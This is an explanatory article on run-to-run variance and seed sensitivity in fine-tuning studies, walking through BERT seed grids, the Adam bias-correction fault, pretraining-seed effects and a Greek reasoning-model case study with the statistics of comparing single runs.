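# Run-to-run variance and hyperparameter sensitivity in small fine-tuning studies, and what factorial experiments can show

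## What changes when the same model is fine-tuned twice

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned a general task, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. For example, a language model trained to predict web text might be fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled prompts to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. At each step, the training algorithm takes a few examples and computes the loss, a measure of how poorly the network's outputs fit them. It then works out how the loss would change if each of the network's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) moved slightly, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning the same model twice with the same data and settings generally produces two different models with different test scores.

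Run-to-run variance is a practical problem because fine-tuning studies mostly compare scores. If method A beats method B by one point, but two repetitions of method A can also differ by one point, the comparison is weak evidence that A is better. A *run* is one complete training of a model, from the starting weights to the final checkpoint (the weights saved at the end). A *recipe* is everything the experimenter fixes before a run: the base model, the data, the method and the settings.

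### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and hyperparameters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, writes the new matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an n × n matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. With n = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant of the method, explains that after training one can add the product into W and discard the two small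 matrices.

Hyperparameters are the settings the experimenter chooses. The learning rate scales the size of each step, the batch size is the number of examples used for each step, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the dataset. LoRA adds the rank and α. For example, *AQLoRA*, a paper by Islam (2026) on faster LoRA training, uses rank 8, α = 16, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ that falls along a cosine curve, one epoch, and 48 examples per step. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the learning rate is usually the most important hyperparameter, and LoRA typically needs one about ten times as large as full fine-tuning.

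### Where two runs of one recipe part ways

Computers generate random numbers from a chosen starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Fine-tuning uses these numbers in several places. The pretrained weights are the same in every run, but some newly added parameters start from random values. In LoRA, these are the entries of A. A classifier often also gets a new final layer, or head, that turns the network's internal values into labels. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained such a head from random values in some of their comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The order of the training examples is also random, and it affects the result because each step starts from the weights produced by earlier steps. Many recipes also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values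 at each step to discourage memorisation.

The code determines which of these the seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used three training seeds but later noted that the seed had controlled the initial values and the dropout, not the shuffling, so all three runs went through the data in the same order. The paper treats the spread across its runs as a lower bound on the full effect of the seed. That seems fair, but it is hard to guess how much is missing because the effects of the different sources do not simply add up.

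Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that the effects of different sources of randomness can be far from additive. They trained a small image classifier from scratch 100 times for each source, holding the other sources fixed, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. It was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.23 when only the random alterations of the training images varied, and 0.22 when the only randomness came from the low-level GPU library. If these four effects were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.47, but it was 0.26 when everything varied at once. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training, which amplifies even tiny differences,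 so that once two runs have separated, another source of randomness adds little. When they changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, the final accuracies varied about as much as before. Fine-tuning may not behave the same way, because it starts from trained weights and usually takes far fewer steps.

Changing the seed normally doesn't change which examples are in the training set. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a LoRA-type system for a competition, reports that a new seed changed the initial values, the order and the dropout, "but never which items are trained on". Yet the dataset is a sample of the examples that somebody could have collected, and a different sample would have given a different model. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tried to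 measure this effect on five tasks, two of which used fine-tuned language models. They ran 200 trainings per source of variation. Resampling the data produced the largest variance, and the initial values generally accounted for less than half as much. However, each resampling also changed the test items, and a simple model of test-set noise fitted the observed spread well, so a good part of the apparent effect of the training data may come from the test set.

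### What a fixed seed leaves open

Two runs with the same seed and dataset can still differ because computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) equals 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small units. *DASH* (2026) describes one case in attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. When the GPU computes the gradients (the directions in which the weights should move), several units add their partial results to the same total in no fixed order, so the total can differ slightly each time.

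PyTorch is the most common training library, and its documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), lists the fast versions of attention as deterministic when computing outputs but non-deterministic by default when computing gradients. A finished model may therefore give identical answers every time, even though repeating its training would not produce the same model. Users can require deterministic operations, which often makes the computation slower, but even then PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. Different GPU types may also add numbers in different orders, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that training on two types can produce models with similar accuracy but very different individual predictions.

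Experiments disagree about how much results vary when the seed is fixed. In the image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen, the GPU library alone spread the final accuracies nearly as widely as all the sources of variation together (0.22 points against 0.26). A later paper, *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026), trained image generators from scratch and retrained one of them 24 times with every seed fixed. The final weights differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied. Neither experiment involved fine-tuning, so the safest working assumption for a fine-tuning study is that fixing the seed does not make runs identical, and that the remaining variation has to be measured in the set-up being used.

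Deterministic settings can make a run repeatable on one machine, but that run is still a single draw from the possible outcomes, and there is no more reason to treat it as representative of the recipe than any other. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) argue more generally in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that an experiment with all its noise removed supports conclusions only about a single training configuration on a single test set.

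### Run deviation and evaluation error

A small model separates the two kinds of luck in a score:

score = recipe mean + run deviation + evaluation error

The recipe mean is the average over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The run deviation is how much better or worse one trained model truly is than that average, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the run-to-run variance. The evaluation error arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and because a model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently the next time. Its variance is the evaluation variance. If the run deviation and the evaluation error are independent, their variances add.

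For a test of n independent items and a model with true accuracy p, the standard deviation of the evaluation error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Take an invented recipe with a mean accuracy of 70% and a run deviation whose standard deviation is 2 points:

| Test items | Evaluation error (SD, points) | Whole score (SD, points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

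Going from 100 items to 1,000 halves the uncertainty. After that, more items achieve almost nothing, since the 2 points of run deviation stay where they are. Suppose the budget allows 4,000 answers. One run that answers 4,000 items gives a score with a standard deviation of 2.1 points; the average of four runs with 1,000 items each has 1.2. (This treats the items as a fresh draw for each run. Usually all runs take the same test, and a hard set of items then lowers every score together, which largely cancels in a comparison of two recipes and does not cancel in a claim about absolute accuracy.)

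Dufour and colleagues measured both parts of the variation directly by training 25 image generators that differed only in their seeds and drawing ten sets of images from each. The standard deviation was 0.438 between models and 0.137 between sets of images from the same model. Drawing ten times as many images would divide the second number by about three but would not change the first.

Even with a fixed test, some of the spread in scores across runs is luck with individual items, which is hard to separate from differences in true accuracy. When a question is near the edge of a model's ability, whether a given run gets it right is partly chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, computes how much variance this chance would cause on its own. It is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all items, divided by n², where εᵢ is the share of runs that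 get item i wrong and n is the number of items. Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance of the test scores and multiplies the difference by n/(n − 1) to estimate the variance in true accuracy.

He applied the formula to two sizes of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance in test scores for the smaller model and 86% for the larger. Picking the best of many seeds would be close to useless for the smaller model, and indeed the top 15% of its seeds on one set of items beat the average by just 0.09 points on another.

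Repeating an evaluation can also make the evaluation error look like zero. *WinDOM* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), reports that one checkpoint got exactly 278 of 510 items correct in each of three evaluations on three GPUs. Accuracy varied by up to 0.9 points across three training seeds. The paper concludes that training is the only source of variance in its numbers, which is right for those 510 items. On another 510 items of the same kind, chance alone would shift the score by about 2.2 points (one standard deviation).

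### The run as the unit of replication

In an invented example, four runs of recipe A score 69, 70, 72 and 73, with a mean of 71. Four runs of recipe B score 72, 73, 75 and 76, with a mean of 74.

- The standard deviation is 1.8 points for each recipe: sum the squared distances from the mean, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. Papers sometimes confuse it with the variance. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, give the name "variance" to a formula with a square root in it.
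- The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean itself. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.9 points.
- A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For recipe A it runs from 68.1 to 73.9.
- The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the recipes were in truth equally good. A standard t-test gives 0.06 here; which test suits so few runs is a separate question.
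- Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. If recipe B were truly 3 points better, four runs each would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time.

If each of the eight models answers 1,000 questions, the experiment has 8,000 answers. For a claim about the recipes, however, the 1,000 answers from one trained model amount to one observation, because the claim concerns models that nobody has trained yet. Testing the difference on all 8,000 answers lowers the p-value from 0.06 to 0.003, but the smaller value applies only to the claim that these eight particular models would keep their order on new questions. The unit of replication, which an experimenter must repeat for the claim to generalise, is the run. Dufour and colleagues follow this rule by basing their confidence interval, 34.74 ± 0.18, on 25 model means. Counting all 250 evaluations as independent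 would have shrunk the margin to about ±0.06 without adding any knowledge about the recipe.

A single run per recipe can't reveal the run deviation. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, as Alderete and colleagues summarise them, single-run comparisons found a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real improvements. Large effects can still be credible without repeated runs. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models fine-tuned with LoRA as tutors, had one run per condition and acknowledges that small differences between ranks could be noise from the initial values. Its main result is a collapse in 100% of cases at every rank tested. Each rank had its own run, so the collapse recurred across separate trainings, and a lucky seed is a poor explanation for it.

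## Initialisation and data order: BERT in 2020 and 278 pretrained models in 2026

Much of the early evidence about seeds in fine-tuning comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT (340 million weights) 2,100 times, varying only two seeds and keeping the data and hyperparameters fixed. One seed set the initial values of the new classification layer, which holds 2,048 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model. The other set the order of the training examples. Earlier studies had generally used one seed for both.

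### Every initialisation with every data order

The four tasks came from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. In MRPC the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing (3,700 training examples), in RTE whether one sentence follows from another (2,500), in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical (8,600), and in SST whether a film review is positive (67,000). For the first three tasks, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 initialisations with 25 data orders and trained the model once with each pair, giving 625 runs per task. For SST they used 15 of each, giving 225 runs.

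They then computed the standard deviation of the validation scores over all runs, over runs that shared an initialisation, and over runs that shared a data order. In points out of 100 (for CoLA, hundredths of a correlation coefficient), the averages were:

| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same initialisation | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
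| Same data order | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two sources contribute about equally. That is right, but fixing either one hardly narrows the spread. On MRPC, runs with the same initialisation still have about 90% of the total variance, and runs with the same data order about 94%. So the average effects of the two seeds account for roughly 16% together. The other 84% comes from the particular pairing, or from randomness that neither seed controlled, such as GPU rounding. With one run per pair, nobody can separate those two. (How a seed's average effect can vanish in such a grid is a matter for the later section on a computer-use agent.)

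The paper also reports that some seeds are better than others. For each task, it compares the best initialisation with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, using analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether groups have different means. All eight p-values were below 0.05. However, the best and worst were picked after the averages were known. If 25 equally good seeds had 25 runs each, the highest average would still lie about two standard errors above the overall mean and the lowest about two below, and a test between them would typically give p ≈ 0.008. Five of the eight reported values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, about what chance alone would produce. The other three are much smaller and probably reflect real differences: initialisation on MRPC (0.000002) and RTE (0.0003), and data order on SST (0.00001).

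Initialisation number 12 came first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST, which also suggests that the initialisation matters. The classification layer has the same shape in all four tasks, so the same seed gives it the same starting values each time. If the rankings were random, some seed would reach the top three on every task in about one such experiment in 200. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the criterion wasn't set in advance.

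On the three smaller tasks, a fraction of the runs diverged, ending near the score a model gets by always giving the most common answer. The scores on MRPC and RTE therefore have two peaks, one for working models and one for failures, and the worst seeds failed most often. Failures usually showed early. With a budget equivalent to 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan in the paper's simulations was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of the training, and finish the remaining 11.

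### How much the best seed inflates a result

The best of the 625 MRPC runs scored 91.4, above the published 90.9 of both RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were newer and generally stronger models. On RTE the best run reached 77.3, about seven points above earlier results for the same BERT. These gains came from trying many more random seeds than earlier studies had, not from any improvement to BERT. Dodge and colleagues offered the comparison partly as a warning about tables that rank models by published scores.

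If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n runs lies above the mean by a fixed number of standard deviations:

| Runs tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in SDs above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 |

Suppose two equally good recipes produce scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one team reports the best of ten runs and the other reports a single run, the first recipe will look 3.1 points better on average. If the second team instead reports the best of three, the first recipe will still look 1.4 points better on average.

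Part of the best run's excess over the mean is luck with the test items. In the previous section's invented recipe, with 2 points of run deviation and 1,000 test items, the score had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best of ten runs then scores about 3.8 points above the mean. If the evaluation errors are independent, that checkpoint would keep about 2.5 of those points on new questions and lose the other 1.3. Somebody deploying the checkpoint can fairly count the 2.5 points, but an estimate of the recipe's performance should include none of the 3.8, because the next person to run it once can expect the mean.

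Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, studied this selection with real runs. They split the usual validation sets in half, chose the best run on one half and scored it on the other. The expected score on the first half can only rise with more tries, but on the second half it eventually fell, and they recommend stopping at five or ten tries. The fall may be partly caused by their method. They simulated the tries by drawing repeatedly from the same 50 runs, so with many tries they kept choosing the same few runs, and the expected score moved towards whatever those runs happened to score on the second half. Extra tries should normally help less and less without lowering the score.

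Dodge and several co-authors had proposed a way of reporting all this in *Show Your Work* (2019): give the expected best score for every number of tries, from one up to the number actually made. To estimate it, sort the B observed scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, x_B. If one draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, the chance that none exceeds xᵢ is (i/B)ⁿ. This gives

expected best of n = Σ xᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

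For the four scores 69, 70, 72 and 73 and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 71.9. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimator is biased. It is too low on average because a draw can include the same run twice. Averaging the higher score from each of the six pairs of different runs gives 72.2 and removes the bias.

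In reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) reported simulations in which the unbiased estimator varied more from sample to sample than the original one. As a result, the original estimator's error was smaller on average, and it led less often to the wrong choice between two models. For a small study, stating n, the number of tries, matters much more than the choice of estimator. The number of tries can change which model scores higher. In *Show Your Work*, where each try also drew new hyperparameters, logistic regression beat a neural network for budgets under ten tries and lost for larger ones.

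### Failed runs and a missing correction

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested two common explanations for why so many BERT runs failed, that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable and that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near 0.69, which is −ln(1/2), the loss from giving two labels equal probability. These models had not learned their training examples. Their gradients had shrunk to almost nothing in the lower layers, so most of the network had stopped learning. Forgetting did occur in the upper layers, but Mosbach and colleagues regard it as a consequence of the failure.

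To test the effect of dataset size, they cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI (a question-answering task) to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. With the customary three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed, on CoLA. Runs on small datasets had failed more often mainly because three epochs gave them few training steps.

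Both groups also found a fault in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a running average of each gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam's inventors included a correction for this, but BERT's original code left it out, and several widely used libraries copied the omission. With the usual settings, the correction multiplies the size of step t by

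√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, step 10 is more than six times too large and step 100 about three times. Three epochs on RTE, in batches of 16, take fewer than 500 steps, so every step of an uncorrected run is too large. On a large dataset, most of the training happens after the error has become small, which explains why fine-tuning on large tasks had seemed stable.

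Zhang and colleagues ran 50 seeds with the correction and 50 without it on each of four tasks. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing, and the correction greatly narrowed the spread of scores. They list the 2020 grid of Dodge and colleagues among the studies that used the uncorrected version. If half the runs score 53% and the other half 67%, the standard deviation is 7 points with no other variation, and the grid's figure for RTE was 6.9. Much of the variation in the grid therefore probably came from which pairs of seeds made training fail without the correction.

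Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared the result, over 25 seeds, with the original recipe and with Mixout, an earlier remedy that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. Each cell gives the mean, the standard deviation and the best score:

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9 / 4.5 / 67.5 | 84.0 / 3.9 / 91.2 | 45.6 / 25.6 / 64.6 |
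| Mixout | 65.3 / 7.9 / 74.4 | 87.8 / 3.8 / 91.8 | 51.9 / 20.9 / 64.0 |
| Corrected, 20 epochs | 67.3 / 2.7 / 71.1 | 90.3 / 0.8 / 91.7 | 62.1 / 1.8 / 65.3 |

On MRPC and CoLA, the new recipe raised the mean score by 6 and 16 points respectively, but the best score by less than one point. Anyone who reported only the best of 25 seeds would have found almost nothing wrong with the original recipe. On RTE, Mixout ranks first by best score, but the new recipe ranks first by mean.

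The fault had also distorted comparisons between methods. Zhang and colleagues retested several techniques proposed for stabilising BERT, this time with the correction, and most of the gains shrank. One technique, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, no longer helped noticeably. The earlier papers had compared these techniques with a baseline that had the fault, so part of their apparent advantage came from compensating for it. Longer training helped on most tasks. On a version of MNLI (another entailment task) cut to 1,000 examples, it raised the mean from 52.2 to 67.5 and reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 to 1.1. On the full CoLA dataset, however, the mean fell slightly, from 63.0 to 62.4.

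So what people had called seed noise was partly a hyperparameter problem, and its size depended on the training recipe as much as on the model or the task. Correcting the recipe did not remove all the variation. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with practically the same training loss still differed in validation accuracy, and they attributed this to differences in generalisation. That seems plausible, but RTE has only 278 validation items, so chance on individual items could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points, and the remaining spread was 2.7.

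### Five seeds of RoBERTa

A more recent study by Zhou and colleagues (listed in the published version as Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) found the problem in RoBERTa-large too. They fine-tuned the model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.07 points on a task with 364,000 training examples to 18.2 on a version of RTE, but across tasks it correlated only weakly with training set size (−0.25).

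RTE appears twice among the 13 tasks because two benchmark collections include it. Both versions had about 2,500 training examples and were trained in batches of ten for ten epochs. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the five runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, they averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2, which would fit two failed runs near 50% and three normal ones in the low 80s. The test items also differed, so this is only weak evidence that the learning rate caused the difference (tuning is covered below). When scores split into two groups like this, the overall standard deviation doesn't describe either group, so it is more useful to report how many runs failed and how the rest scored.

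The same paper contains an unplanned check on the best-of-n table. Zhou and colleagues list one score per task, each with its own seed, to show that their set-up reproduced published results. With five seeds, the best score should exceed the mean by about 1.16 standard deviations. That is 0.7 points on CoLA, where the listed score is 0.8 above the five-seed mean, and 1.1 points on MRPC, where it is 0.9 above.

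The paper's main contribution is a measure of agreement on single predictions. For two runs, consistency is the share of test items to which both models give the same answer, right or wrong. Correct-consistency is the share that both get right. The paper reports the average over the ten pairs of runs that five seeds give. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy barely moved between seeds (85.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.24), yet two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. On WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they disagreed on 21%. Two models with nearly equal scores can therefore give different answers to the same case, which matters if the model will sort individual requests or patients.

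One conclusion in the paper rests on a number that cannot be right. For a task with two labels,

share both right = (accuracy of A + accuracy of B − 1 + agreement) / 2

For BoolQ this gives 82.4%, as reported. For MRPC, with an accuracy of 90.3% and an agreement of 92.2%, it gives 86.4%. The paper instead reports 52.3% and takes it as a sign that consistent predictions are often wrong. The MRPC accuracies and agreements are compatible with each other, so the error is probably in the 52.3% figure.

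### The seed of pretraining

All the BERT runs described so far started from the same pretrained weights. Pretraining also has a random seed, which most fine-tuning studies hold fixed without saying so because they download one base model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds, found early evidence that the pretraining seed matters. For each pretraining seed, the study trained five systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to and measured their gender bias. The average bias for each seed had a standard deviation of 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the averages of random groups of five runs would have had a standard deviation of 0.05.

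Yang and Park (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small six-layer language models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities through facts such as the distance between two cities. It identified cities by numbered names and never gave their coordinates, so a model could infer their locations only from these facts. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the signed angle between two line segments, each joining a pair of cities. In each training question, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Yang and Park counted an answer within 10 degrees as correct. Guessing scored 0.06, and they treated any score up to 0.205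 as no generalisation.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a band of 5%, but scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. By the paper's criterion, 216 of the 278 models did not generalise, and only 15 reached 0.30. Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to generalise somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the top 15, about as many as a random pick of 27 would. Accuracy on new questions of the training kind had a median of 0.89 and was about the same for models that never generalised as for those that did.

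The factor of seven between the extremes needs careful interpretation because they are the lowest and highest of 278 draws, and each score is the best of repeated evaluations from a single fine-tuning run. To measure the effect of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park took seven of the models and fine-tuned each with fourteen different data orders. The model they had placed in the top group (0.40 or more) then had a median of 0.392, so some of its original lead was luck. The two weakest models never exceeded 0.10. Yang and Park attributed 89.9% of the variance across these 98 runs to the pretraining seed.

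That percentage depends on which seven models one takes. Yang and Park had chosen them to cover the whole range: one from the top group, one from the next, three from the borderline and two that did not generalise. In the full population more than three quarters do not generalise. The share credited to pretraining is

variance between models / (variance between models + variance within a model)

and picking extremes inflates the variance between models. The medians of the seven have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The authors noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each. There the standard deviation between models was 0.036 and within a model 0.021, and the share fell to 73.6%. This is the figure to quote. It is still large, though the contest was uneven: the pretraining seed set every initial weight and the order of the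 data over 656,000 steps, while the fine-tuning seed set only the order over about 33,000.

Further experiments support the idea that the seed affects the score through the internal map of the cities that a model forms in pretraining. When Yang and Park gave the network the cities' true coordinates during training, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but with shuffled coordinates it stayed at 0.17. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations also raised their scores, to 0.28 and 0.27, while imitating its outputs had no such effect.

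### A second grid, with the same weakness

The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. Yang and Park separated their effects with the design Dodge and colleagues had used for fine-tuning in 2020. They combined the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each, then pretrained and fine-tuned a model for all 100 pairs. Three of the ten original pairs, in which both came from the same seed, scored between 0.30 and 0.41. Only two of the 90 new pairs reached 0.30, with scores of 0.36 and 0.35, and each beat both of the original models it combined. Models with the best original model's initial weights averaged 0.15 across the other data orders, and models with its data order averaged 0.18 across the other initial weights.

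Yang and Park read this as an interaction, in which a good model needs a fortunate combination of initial weights and data order, and neither is good in itself. They point out that each cell holds a single pretraining run, which limits the claim. The variation between fine-tuning seeds is too small to explain a drop from 0.41 to 0.15. But no two pretraining runs share both initial weights and data order. If GPU rounding alone can give two such runs different scores, as Summers and Dinneen's results with image classifiers suggest it might, then the good scores come from unrepeatable runs rather than fortunate combinations. Pretraining a few of the cells twice would test this.

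Two other features of the grid may make the average effects of the seeds look smaller than they are. The ten seeds were chosen to cover all groups, so the best ones were included because their original pairings had done unusually well, and some drop was to be expected in any new pairing. The evidence against average effects is also a correlation across only ten seeds between a seed's original score and its average in new pairings (−0.12 for initial weights, 0.02 for data order). With ten points, a correlation of −0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.55, which is easily wide enough to allow for a moderate effect of the initial weights.

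It is less clear whether the pretraining seed matters as much for ordinary language models. Yang and Park also used Pythia, a family of public models with ten pretraining seeds at each of two sizes. They taught the models invented facts about people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. With one fine-tuning run per model, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million. They fine-tuned two of the weaker larger models again with four seeds, and the averages were 0.28 and 0.37, close to the first scores of 0.30 and 0.39. This suggests that at least the low scores were not due to chance variation in fine-tuning.

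If a study starts from one downloaded base model, adding fine-tuning seeds does not reduce the variation from pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The study can support a claim about a recipe applied to that base model. Showing that one kind of pretraining prepares models better for fine-tuning requires several pretraining runs of each kind, which only the developer could afford for most large models.

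## Three seeds of one Greek reasoning model

The BERT experiments were large because they were designed to measure the effect of seeds. Most teams want to compare recipes, and they train each one once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* that they worked this way for several weeks at Sophea AI, a company in Athens, before repeating a run.

The team was fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with about 35 billion weights, to write out its reasoning in Greek. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token (a word or a piece of one). The corpus contained 59,107 Greek problems with written-out reasoning, nearly all of it synthetic, and 58,985 mostly Greek instructions and conversations without reasoning. The team trained with LoRA at rank 32 for one epoch and tested each model on 1,000 Greek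 questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The original model averaged 77.2 over the three subjects, and the best of 15 fine-tuned models reached 76.5. The team blamed the corpus and built five more corpora.

Finally, they trained one recipe with three different seeds. This recipe used only the problems with reasoning. The seed determined the initial values of LoRA's matrix A and the order of the data.

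| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Requested answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The means span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to this spread. Every difference between single runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than 7.7 points, and they write that the result invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They no longer recommend any version of the corpus, any data selection method, or a particular model for each subject.

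The range of the three runs, 7.7 points, is a rough and lenient threshold for judging differences between single runs. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2 points. Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than 7.7 points about one time in five, and a difference between single runs would have to exceed 12.2 points to reach p < 0.05.

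### Where the lost points were

Almost the whole drop came from logic. The mean weights the three subjects equally, so we can remove logic and average the other two. The three seeds then score about 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points.

The logic score is an average over questions whose correct answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one change of seed cut accuracy on the "true" questions from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now tended to answer "unknown", while accuracy on the other two classes stayed the same. Since "true" is one of three classes and logic is one of three subjects, this 67-point fall lowers the overall mean by 7.5 points. If this was the run with seed 43, as seems likely from the numbers, the shift toward "unknown" explains nearly all of the 7.7-point difference.

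The figure of 4.4 is therefore a useful yardstick for the mean score but for little else. Logic scores alone ranged over 20.6 points, so a 15-point difference in logic could easily be noise, while a five-point difference in mathematics might be real. The team also later found that 175 of the 450 logic questions in their original test overlapped with the training pool, and removing them changed individual models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points. The seed runs' scores seem to come from that original test, so the figure of 4.4 may not apply to the cleaned test.

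### Measures that held still, and one that did not

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that measures other than accuracy barely changed between seeds. In all three runs the reasoning was entirely in Greek, and its median length was 132, 148 and 152 words. They concluded that behaviour is stable across seeds, unlike accuracy.

That is true of these measures, but more because the changes are so large than because the measures vary little. Relative to its mean, length varied slightly more between seeds than accuracy did (7% against 6%). But the original model wrote a median of 1,010 words, so fine-tuning shortened the reasoning by some 80 times the standard deviation between seeds. The language measure can't vary much at its ceiling, as noted in the paper, but its change was also very large. None of the original model's 1,000 traces was in Greek, compared with at least 97% for every fine-tuned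 model. A claim that one corpus gives traces ten words shorter than another would need as many repeated runs as a claim about accuracy.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) is a similar case. It compared two seeds for each of four ways of fine-tuning two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and measured the share of answers with a valid reasoning trace. At the end of training, the two seeds differed by up to 6.6 percentage points. In one condition, however, the share fell to zero by step 700 under both seeds, and two seeds are enough to show an effect that large.

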